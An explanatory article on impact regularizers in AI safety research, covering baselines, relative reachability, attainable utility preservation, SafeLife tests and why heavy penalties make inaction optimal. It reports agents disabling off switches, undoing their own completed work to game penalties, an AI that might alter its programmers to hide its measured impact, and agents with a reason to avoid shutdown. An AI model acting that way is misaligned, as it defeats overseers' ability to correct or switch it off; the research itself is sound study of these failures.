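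Arbital recommends listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. A delivery robot restricted to approved routes and speeds can't invent a new way to disturb people, but it can't use a good route that nobody has approved. An agent could instead check unfamiliar plans with its users, although this works only if it describes the plans honestly and keeps accepting corrections. Impact regularizers penalize large changes to the world in general, so designers don't have to name every harmful one.

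## How impact regularizers work and what tests of them found

A designer can describe a clean dining room to a robot, but can't list everything the robot should leave alone while cleaning it. AI researchers treat this as a version of the frame problem, the old difficulty of stating everything that an action does not change. Impact regularizers give the robot a reason to change little, in the hope that it will leave things like vases and furniture alone even if nobody mentioned them.

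### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens without such a penalty. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but resources are too limited for all of them to be high at once. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes.

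If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective provably ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only revenue and quality. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and quality start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and no value can fall below 0. The four values then total 16 at the start. As the system optimizes, the total may rise as high as 20, with every value at 5. But the best state under the objective has revenue and quality at 7.07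 and the other two at 0. That total is 14.1, so the designers end up worse off than if they had never run the system.

Under the theorem for the general case, total value eventually falls below any given level, whatever optimization method the robot uses, if two conditions hold. At least one attribute missing from the robot's objective must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

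If the system has to keep diversity and well-being at 6, revenue and quality can rise only to 3.74 each, but the total for all four is 19.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided that the objective values the included attributes correctly. However, the system would need a list of the attributes to hold constant, and the designers left those attributes out because they couldn't list them all. Impact regularizers are meant to have a similar effect without the list.

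The argument depends on attributes competing for the same resources. A robot gains nothing by breaking a vase that isn't in its way.

### The baseline and the weight

Lindner and colleagues write most impact regularizers in one form:

reward = R(s) − λ d(s, s′)

R is the task reward, s is the actual state, and s′ is the baseline state, which the world would be in under the reference course of events. The deviation measure, d, quantifies how far apart the two states are. Designers must choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight λ.

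*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a penalty rather than a constraint because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A constraint against irreversible actions would forbid breaking the eggs, however large the reward for the omelette. With a suitable penalty weight λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

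The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if the agent is the only source of change, but most environments change on their own. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state is out of reach, so a robot with this baseline has a reason to take the dish away, a behavior they call interference.

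An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to intervene. But it may have a reason to undo its own useful work after collecting the reward, which researchers call offsetting. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency*, which compares each action with waiting for one step. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes the change, and is never penalized for waiting.

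A one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, waiting would not prevent it. Implementers therefore simulate two futures and compare them. In one, the agent takes the action and then waits, and in the other, it waits from the start.

Even with these simulations, an agent may have no reason to prevent a delayed effect of its own action. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The robot incurs the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase, so the robot has no reason to close the door. An inaction baseline that runs from the start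 does give it a reason, because in that baseline the door never opens and the vase survives.

Both kinds of inaction baseline also assume that doing nothing is harmless. An agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, with a stepwise baseline, this agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway.

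Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large penalty weight λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is too reckless. Other researchers try a range of values and keep the one that works best, but this requires a way to recognize side effects.

### Relative reachability

A gridworld of three cells is small enough to compare deviation measures by hand. It has a closed door on the left, a robot in the middle and a vase on the right. At each step, the robot can open or close the door, permanently break the vase by knocking it over, or wait. The door is open or closed and the vase is intact or broken, so this world has four states. Nothing changes while the robot waits, so all the baselines are the same state for its first action.

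Some early penalties measured how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be 0 if the robot can't get from state x to state y, and otherwise 0.9 to the power of N, where N is the smallest number of steps it needs. The penalty 1 − R(s; s′) is 0.1 for opening the door and 1 for breaking the vase. Because 1 is the maximum, a robot that had broken one vase would incur no further penalty for breaking any others in the room.

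Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, measures the average loss of access to every state:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. Opening the door puts both closed-door states one step further away, which lowers their reachability by 0.1 and 0.09, so the penalty averaged over the four states is 0.0475. Breaking the vase puts both intact-vase states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.475, ten times as large. Each additional broken vase would add to the penalty.

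The exact calculation requires a simulator to compute the baseline and the reachability of every state from every other. A world with a million states has about a trillion ordered pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead of every state.

### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each one. Its penalty is the change in these abilities:

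Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

reward = R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for that goal. Scale(s) is usually the sum of Qᵢ(s, wait) over all the auxiliary goals, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

In the three-cell world, suppose one auxiliary goal earns a point for every step with an intact vase and the other earns a point for every step with a closed door. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting keeps both values at 10. Opening the door lowers the door value to 9.1, because the robot could close it again on the next step. Breaking the vase lowers the vase value to 1. Dividing these drops by the scale of 20 gives a penalty of 0.045 for opening the door and 0.45 for breaking the vase.

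If each action also earned 1 point of task reward, any λ between about 2.2 and 22 would make the robot open the door and leave the vase intact. The range is this wide because the vase penalty is ten times the door penalty. The better a measure separates harmful changes from necessary ones, the less precisely the designer has to set λ.

AUP needs a designated "wait" action and one value function for each auxiliary goal, which is far less than a table of all pairs of states. The auxiliary goals don't have to include the correct objective. Turner and colleagues argue that broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers care about.

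Relative reachability is nearly a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary goal for each state, but it penalizes only decreases in the agent's ability to achieve those goals, whereas AUP also penalizes increases. Turner and colleagues penalized increases to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent about to be shut down could achieve nothing if it waited, so disabling the switch increases its abilities relative to that baseline. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every change can also impede desirable ones.

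### Future tasks and final impact

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent receives an additional reward for being in a good position to do so:

r(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to reach i from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its current task.

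In the three-cell world, with γ = 0.9 and every state equally likely to be the next goal, the sum is 0.9025 while the vase is intact, whether the door is open or closed. It falls to 0.475 when the vase breaks.

If the vase's owner is about to smash it to make a mosaic, the robot scores higher by stopping them (0.9025) than by letting the vase break (0.475). To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues run a baseline policy, such as waiting, from the start. They then replace Nᵢ(s) with the number of steps to the goal from the actual state or from the baseline state, whichever is larger. With this change, saving a vase that would break by default gives 0.4275 and letting it break gives 0.475, so the robot has no reason to interfere.

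In deterministic worlds, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. If the vase is intact in the baseline, opening the door lowers the sum by 0.0475 and breaking the vase lowers it by 0.475, the same amounts as the penalties calculated above. The method needs a distribution of future tasks, a baseline policy and an estimate of how long each task would take. Krakovna and colleagues trained a single network to make these estimates, with the goal as one of its inputs.

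Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, propose distance-impact penalties, whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. A simple penalty with this property is the change in distance from the baseline at each step:

penalty = λ [m(s_next, s′_next) − m(s, s′)]

where m is a distance between states. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate distances cancel and only the last one remains. If m counts the objects that differ from the baseline, the robot loses λ for opening the door and gets it back for closing the door, but never recovers the λ it loses for breaking the vase. Under AUP, the robot would incur a second penalty for closing the door, of about 0.05λ.

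The cancellation is the same as in potential-based shaping, but the final distance can be above zero, so the penalty can change which policy is best. The method needs a baseline and a sensible distance measure. Counting changed objects, for example, treats an open door as being as bad as a broken vase. *All's Well That Ends Well* reports that the penalties prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds while still letting the agent complete its task. The penalties also work with agents that learn without a model of their environment.

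### Tests in small gridworlds

In their 2018 work, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures in three gridworlds. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and had a perfect model of what would happen if it waited. For every combination, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and averaged the results over 20 runs. They rescaled a hidden performance measure so that 1 represented the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

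In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and the attainable utility measure both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agent took the dish off the belt, but close to 1 with either inaction baseline. A second world rewarded the agent for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell. Most penalties with the ordinary inaction baseline scored 0 because the agent put the vase back, while all penalties with the stepwise one did well. In the third world, a box blocked the way to the goal, and the shortest route irreversibly pushed it into a corner. The older unreachability penalty scored 0 under every baseline, while the two newer measures scored close to 1.

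Agents without any penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so those two tests mainly checked whether a penalty caused new problems. Only the box test checked whether a penalty prevented a side effect. The researchers also chose each penalty weight using the hidden performance measure, which already counts side effects. A designer who had such a measure could put it in the reward.

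Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds in *Conservative Agency*. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and a side effect subtracted 2 from a score the agent didn't see. The agents learned 30 random auxiliary rewards over 6,000 episodes, with the penalty weight λ set to 0.67. In the table, "yes" means the agent achieved the best available outcome.

| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids person | Leaves off switch alone | Leaves rescued vase safe | Lets pallet pass |
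|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, penalty on decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

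Full AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The version without a model disabled the off switch because it compared only one step. If an auxiliary goal earns a point for every step the agent stays on, shutdown reduces its value by 250 points at the discount factor used in the tests, but the one-step comparison shows a difference of only 1.

AUP's advantage over relative reachability is smaller than it appears in the table. Relative reachability ran with an inaction baseline and a penalty on decreases only, and AUP fails the same tests with those settings. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses their baseline and penalizes absolute differences. The stronger evidence for AUP is that it avoided the side effect in the crate world with five random auxiliary rewards, which would be unlikely if the values of different goals were unrelated.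 With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal.

The future-task experiments of 2020 reused the sushi and box worlds. They also included a world where a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and puzzles in which the agent pushes boxes to collect coins. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state did not prevent side effects when the task required an irreversible action. The future-task reward without a baseline policy led the agent to take the sushi. With a baseline policy, the agent avoided the side effects and did not take the sushi.

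### SafeLife

These worlds have at most a few dozen objects and one or two possible side effects each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. Cells next to the agent cannot appear or die, so it can wreck a pattern just by walking past. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones, but none for sparing the green patterns in between. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents performed their tasks well but caused large side effects.

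SafeLife has billions of states, too many to learn a random reward for each. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) let an agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning that reward's value function and most of the remaining steps training on the penalized reward, while the penalty weight λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared this agent with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

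The side effect score measures how far the final arrangement of green cells is from the one that would have existed without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
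| Building, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

Training with AUP took 8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 6 for PPO. Turner and colleagues also tried penalizing every cell that differed from its starting value. On two of the tasks without random cells, this penalty prevented more side effects than AUP, though the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent moved erratically and usually earned no reward, as one would expect when the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline and the world changes by itself.

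The penalty raised the task reward, which is odd because the optimal policy for the task reward alone would earn at least as much as any other. PPO must have learned a suboptimal policy when trained without the penalty. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning, as a shaping reward does. If so, part of AUP's success came from making learning easier, and that part might not carry over to a better learning algorithm.

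Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training. In a separate experiment on the first task, AUP tended to cause more side effects when the levels were more varied, though even its worst settings caused fewer than PPO. Adding auxiliary rewards had helped in the small gridworlds, but here agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one, and the researchers could not explain why. When λ was well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

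Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a wider sweep of penalty weights in SafeLife, with a combined score:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that takes 500 steps to earn the full reward of 1 scores 87.5 before the penalty for side effects, and it loses all of that if its side-effect measure exceeds 0.44. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0.

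Every agent in the sweep scored below 0 on the task of building patterns while new cells appear at random. Some earned fairly high rewards and some caused few side effects, but none did both. These scores are consistent with the 39 percent in the table above, because an agent can cause far fewer side effects than PPO and still have side effects that outweigh its reward on this scale.

Removing patterns was easier, and most agents scored well above 0. Below a λ of about 0.35, the weight made little difference to reward or safety. Above it, the reward soon collapsed, but side effects fell close to zero only at higher weights, so in between the agents earned little reward and still caused side effects. No range of weights here gave both safety and reward, as one did in the three-cell world, where the agent spared the vase and still opened the door. The sweep can't show whether the best policy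 changed abruptly near 0.35 or whether training stopped finding it.

The last task was to reach an exit, either through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that recover from any disturbance. The experimenters varied both λ and the discount factor γ. They had kept γ fairly low in the building task, at 0.97, because agents often destroyed their own patterns by accident. With a higher γ, the later loss would have cancelled the reward for building, leaving agents no reason to start. In the exit task, they expected a higher γ to help agents find distant exits, but it had only a weak effect on the score. A larger λ tended to reduce side effects, but the side effects remained substantial, and no agent reliably learned to take the yellow route.

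### Newer uses and language-model agents

Researchers still use AUP's random rewards and stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines them with a reward for helping others. Its test comes from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal on a 7-by-5 grid, sometimes with vats in the way and sometimes with a person trapped in one.

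The agent learns values for random rewards from its own experience and is penalized if an action lowers them compared with waiting. A second term estimates the same values from the trapped person's position and rewards the agent for actions that raise them. When an empty vat was in the way, an agent with only the task reward left 3.8 percent of vats intact, while one that also had the penalty left 99.5 percent intact. When a person was in the vat, the agent with the penalty rescued them in 0.3 percent of episodes, and adding the second term raised this to 99.8 percent. The agents behaved similarly for weights up to 20, except that at a weight of 1 some smashed empty vats to take a shortcut.

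The impact penalty alone could not distinguish a rescue from vandalism, so Tong and colleagues had to give the agents a reason to help. They also penalized only decreases, the choice that led agents to disable the off switch in the earlier gridworlds. Their own layouts contain no off switch, so they did not test for this behavior. The agents were small networks, and they left language models to future work.

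*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tested an AUP-style penalty with a self-adjusting weight on language-model agents that repaired software and played text adventures. The penalty still compares each proposed action with a cautious default, but it replaces AUP's value functions with scores from weaker models that review the actions. This avoids having to learn how well an agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, which would be very difficult for a program that can edit arbitrary code. However, the penalty now measures the difference between the reviewers' scores for the two actions, so an action that removes the agent's later options incurs no penalty unless that loss affects a reviewer's score.

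## Why impact regularizers can make inaction the best policy

In several of the tests above, agents stopped doing anything useful once the penalty weight λ was high enough. An agent that learns by trial and error can stop for many reasons, so it helps to start with a decision problem small enough to solve exactly.

### The range of useful weights

Suppose an agent has three options. Doing nothing scores 0 and has no impact. A careful plan scores 10 with an impact of 2, and a reckless plan scores 12 with an impact of 8. After the penalty, the plans score 10 − 2λ and 12 − 8λ. The careful plan beats the reckless one when λ is above 1/3 and beats doing nothing when λ is below 5, so the designer has plenty of room for error in choosing λ.

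Now suppose that acting at all adds a fixed amount of impact, however careful the agent is.

| Impact added by acting at all | Reckless plan is best | Careful plan is best | Doing nothing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ below 0.33 | λ from 0.33 to 5 | λ above 5 |
| 20 | λ below 0.33 | λ from 0.33 to 0.45 | λ above 0.45 |
| 40 | λ below 0.25 | never | λ above 0.25 |

Both plans incur the added impact, so it doesn't affect the choice between them and only makes doing nothing more attractive. Once the added impact reaches 28, the careful plan is never the best option.

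At λ = 1 with 20 units added, the careful plan scores −12 and the reckless plan −16, so doing nothing is the best option, and a better planner would also choose it. By contrast, a route planner would have freed Khatib's robot from its place in front of the two pillars, because the goal was still the best point under that robot's objective.

With 40 units added, no penalty weight can select the careful plan, just as none could select the compromise setting on the delivery robot's dial. A constraint that forbade any impact above 45 could select the careful plan, because it would allow that plan at 42 and rule out the reckless plan at 48. But to set the limit between those numbers, the designer would have to know how much impact comes from acting at all.

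AUP had a fixed penalty of this kind in the gridworlds where Turner and colleagues tested it. Reaching the goal ended the attempt, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and all the auxiliary values fell to zero. This made the scaled penalty exactly 1, so reaching the goal earned 1 − λ, no matter how carefully the agent got there. When λ is greater than 1, this reward is negative, and the best policy is to never reach the goal.

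A very large reward for recklessness can also close the window. If the reckless plan earned 100 instead of 12, with no added impact, it would be the best option up to λ = 12.5, and doing nothing would be best above that. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) therefore uses a task reward with an upper bound, chosen so that the AI can get close to the maximum without much difficulty.

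They divide the values of λ into a dangerous range at the low end, a safe range in the middle and an inactive range at the high end. They warn that the safe range may be very narrow, although intuitively it seems wide, and that in some cases it may not exist. A designer could lower λ through a million steps at which the agent stays inactive, then skip the safe range in a single step.

In the example with 20 units added, a designer who starts at λ = 5 and subtracts 0.25 at a time sees the agent do nothing at 0.5 and choose the reckless plan at 0.25. Halving λ each time also misses the window, going from 0.625 to 0.3125. Lowering λ by 10 percent at a time would find it, because the bottom of the window is 27 percent below the top. But the designer doesn't know the window's width in advance, and Lindner and colleagues point out that for any fixed step size, the tuning might jump from inaction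 to unsafe behaviour. In a real deployment, the designer might discover the jump only after the agent has carried out the reckless plan.

### When ordinary actions have large effects

The added impact in the example represents a world that is sensitive to the agent's actions. In a chaotic environment, a small disturbance grows until the world is very different from what it would have been otherwise. Lindner and colleagues argue that every action in such an environment incurs a large penalty, whether the baseline is doing nothing from the beginning or from the previous step. If designers lower λ until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent real side effects, because it doesn't distinguish them from chaotic changes.

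Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for most tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If only atypical actions have large effects, a heavy penalty interferes little with the agent's normal work.

The choice of impact measure can make an ordinary action look significant even in a calm environment. Turner and colleagues found that AUP penalized movement heavily when the discount factor γ was low, because the auxiliary values then depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. If an auxiliary goal is to reach a distant cell, one step toward it divides the goal's discounted value by γ, which raises the value by 0.4 percent at γ = 0.996 but doubles it at γ = 0.5. The higher discount factor worked best in one of their gridworlds, but performance fell as γ approached 1 because the auxiliary values became harder to learn.

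### Why better prediction can make this worse

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't think this should count as high impact, because so many small events could have swung the election.

One solution has the AI estimate how likely each outcome is if someone switches it on and if nobody does. Its impact is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any outcome. The start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so there is a real possibility that the AI is never switched on.

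Suppose the AI can't predict the voter and gives Alice a 50 percent chance whatever it serves. Serving apricots then has an impact of zero. A better predictor might calculate that Alice's chance is 90 percent with apricots and 10 percent with the biscuits the voter would have eaten otherwise, which gives the same breakfast an impact of 0.8.

The better predictor could serve biscuits instead. But if the penalty covers a great many variables, every possible breakfast may change at least one forecast, while doing nothing changes none. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limitations make their approach easier for this reason. Lindner and colleagues expect agents to favor inaction most strongly when they can predict the consequences of their actions in detail, for example with a powerful physics engine. They advise against making the agent a worse predictor, because it needs to predict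 side effects to avoid them.

An agent's predictions may also improve after its designers have tuned λ. At λ = 1 with no added impact, the agent in the example chooses the careful plan. If it later learns that acting at all adds 40 units of impact, it switches to doing nothing. This is inconvenient but fairly safe if doing nothing is harmless.

The article *low impact* describes a more dangerous case, in which the penalty reaches its maximum for every possible act. This happens if impact means the number of things an action affects, because every action affects everything. Even twitching a thumb very slightly moves atoms on the other side of the galaxy. An AI with a crude model of the world may not realize this during training, but once it does, it will assign the same penalty to careful and reckless plans.

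The agent's choice depends on whether doing nothing also has the maximum penalty. If it doesn't, and every plan has an impact of 50, the agent in the example chooses the reckless plan when λ is below 0.24 and does nothing above that. If it does, λ makes no difference and the agent behaves as if there were no penalty. This happened in the sushi gridworld when Krakovna and colleagues penalized agents for making the starting state unreachable. The conveyor belt made that state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always 1. The constant penalty caused no harm there because the agent had no other reason to touch the sushi. But in Krakovna and colleagues' coin puzzles, a reward for being able to return to the starting state failed because collecting a coin put that state out of reach however carefully the agent moved the boxes.

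A very capable agent might also find a way to act while keeping its measured impact low. *low impact* suggests that it might build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturbed the weather, or alter its programmers so that they behaved as they would have without it. A penalty that is sensitive to ordinary actions makes inaction attractive only if the agent can't more easily cancel the effects of acting.

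### Coarser features and exempt outputs

One proposed remedy is to describe the world less finely. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all these variables match. The position of a single atom then makes no difference, but an AI that took over the world would probably disturb many of the variables.

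Lindner and colleagues see two problems with using coarse features. The environment is still chaotic, and some of the differences will show up even in coarse features such as the weather. An advanced AI may also need to change its own features to predict better, and the designers would then lose control over how coarse those features are.

Lindner and colleagues suggest averaging over disturbances that don't come from the agent. If the weather is unpredictable anyway, the agent's movements barely change the probability of rain, even though they change whether it rains on a particular day. In 2021 they knew of no impact regularizer that did this. *low impact* raises the concern that an agent judged only on foreseeable effects might release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. A variable such as total hospital admissions would catch this if the agent could predict well enough,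 because the forecast would rise even if the victims were unknown.

Armstrong and Levinstein think some tasks may have no safe value of λ because news of the AI's work would spread and influence later AI development and economic policy. For these tasks, they propose exempting the AI's output from the penalty. The penalty would compare worlds in which the AI sent a message with worlds in which a random generator produced the same message. In the example, this would exclude the impact of the AI's useful output and count only the impact of anything else it did. However, this leaves the message itself unrestricted, and they acknowledge that it can still be very dangerous.

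### Counting harm instead of change

Most impact regularizers penalize harmless and harmful changes of the same size equally. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty of λ per tonne of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 1 tonne of toxic waste, another releases 3 tonnes of oxygen, and each makes a product worth 10. The reactions score 10 − λ and 10 − 3λ. The AI chooses the toxic reaction for any λ between 0 and 10 and shuts down the plant above 10, so no positive λ makes it choose the oxygen reaction. Such a penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost.

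If the penalty counted only harm, it would not penalize the oxygen or harmless disturbances to the weather, so the wide window for the careful plan would return. But someone would have to specify which changes are harmful in every state the agent might reach. Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem, because a designer who gets these values wrong again has a misspecified objective. *Low impact* objects for the same reason. Avoiding large impacts seemed simpler than avoiding bad ones because it didn't require a definition of "bad".

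Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also define damage in terms of what people value. They call an agent's performance detrimental if the outcome is worse than it would have been had nobody deployed the agent. A robot that breaks a vase meets this definition without causing a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. If the world is worth 100 without the agent and 0 on the unrelated course, an agent that leaves it at 99 has done minor damage, and one that leaves it at 20 has undone most of what people had built up. An agent can't use this definition directly as a penalty, because calculating it requires the designer's true preferences.

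### Undoing an effect

The conveyor-belt test from Krakovna and colleagues shows why an agent might undo its own work. The agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off the belt. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and in it the vase breaks. Suppose 18 steps remain and the agent loses 1 point for each step on which the world differs from the baseline. If it keeps the vase safe, it ends with 32 points. If it puts the vase back and the difference lasts only 3 steps, it ends with 47. The best policy is therefore to rescue the vase, collect the reward, and then put the vase back and let it break.

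An agent that closes the front door behind it when leaving for the shop also undoes an effect, but it should, because this protects the vase in the house from the wind. Krakovna and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of each task. The agent lifts the vase off the belt to keep it intact, so undoing that effect defeats the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent can close it to protect the vase and still complete the errand.

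The stepwise inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to put the vase back on the belt or to close the door. Under AUP, which penalizes gains as well as losses, closing the door would even add to the penalty, because it saves a vase that would otherwise break.

Another option is to penalize only irreversible changes. When Krakovna and colleagues did this with relative reachability and an inaction baseline, the agent left the rescued vase off the belt. An intact vase can still be broken later, so rescuing it made no outcome unreachable, and the agent had no penalty to reduce by putting it back. However, this penalty gives an agent no reason to avoid a mess that it could clean up but never will.

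To get the right behaviour in both cases, Krakovna and colleagues later proposed running the inaction baseline from the start and rewarding every state in which the task remains complete. The agent on the conveyor belt would then earn a point for each step with an intact vase, and would stop earning points if it put the vase back on the belt. The reward must outweigh the penalty for differing from the baseline.

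Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also lead it to ignore harmful side effects of the completed state.
- Some tasks have no completed state. A plant that earns reward for every tonne it produces is never finished.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

One proposal is to use a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to identify the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent would be forbidden to undo those consequences but could undo anything else. This requires an accurate graph and a task with a clear goal, and how to handle tasks without one remains an open question.

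A simpler rule would exempt every consequence of the completed task from the penalty, but this allows too much. In an example from *low impact*, the task is to paint all cars pink. The AI should not be penalised when people notice the new colour, but the rule would also exempt pink paint made of self-replicating machines. Without any exemption, an AI that cured cancer might cause other deaths to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure.

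### Is this the same as oscillation?

An agent that lifts a vase off a belt and then puts it back does so because this gives it a higher total, and a perfect planner with no delay would do the same. CARMEL's swerving in its corridor looks a little similar, since it also reversed what it had just done, but the cause was different. Its steering responded too late, so each correction overshot. The swerves didn't help it reach its target, and a faster response or a lower speed would have stopped them.

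The agent also puts the vase back only once, because it can collect the reward only once. If it earned 50 points for every rescue, it might lift the vase and put it back repeatedly, which would look much more like oscillation. It would still be following the best policy for a bad reward, like the delivery robot that earned points by backing up and driving forward again. An experimenter could distinguish a bad reward from a delayed reaction by shortening the agent's reaction time. This would reduce or stop an oscillation caused by delay, but the agent would still put the vase back.

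### Interfering with other people and agents

An agent may also try to prevent changes that other people or agents cause. Krakovna and colleagues' formal test for this sets the task reward to zero and checks whether any policy scores higher than the baseline policy on the impact term alone. If one does, the impact term gives the agent a reason to interfere.

In their simplest example, the world moves irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent stops it, much as a diner eats a dish of sushi unless a robot takes it away. The agent's extra reward depends on how well it could complete a future task, which is to reach one of the two states. Because the agent can reach either state from the first, with a discount factor of 0.99 it stops the change unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

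By Krakovna and colleagues' definition, an impact term gives the agent no reason to interfere if no policy scores higher than the baseline policy when there is no task reward. They prove that their own term meets this condition in a deterministic world with an inaction baseline. The same property makes inaction the best policy when the task reward is too small to outweigh the penalty. Designers can't remove the property without giving the agent a reason to interfere.

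Impact is harder to penalize correctly when events are random. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90 percent. The agent can't tell from an average over both cases which one it is in. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's world with a baseline in which every chance event turns out the same way, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

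The inaction baseline can also make the penalty too small when several agents share a task. If two AIs would each take over when the other stopped, each can calculate that its own actions make almost no difference, even though together they have a large impact. *low impact* credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making AIs indifferent to one another when their separate decisions could have a large combined impact, but they describe this as a patch for a particular problem.

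### When doing nothing is dangerous

A cleaning robot can usually stop without causing harm, but a car on a highway can't. Lindner and colleagues point out that even a baseline in which the AI does nothing from the start may include a crash, because the AI may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

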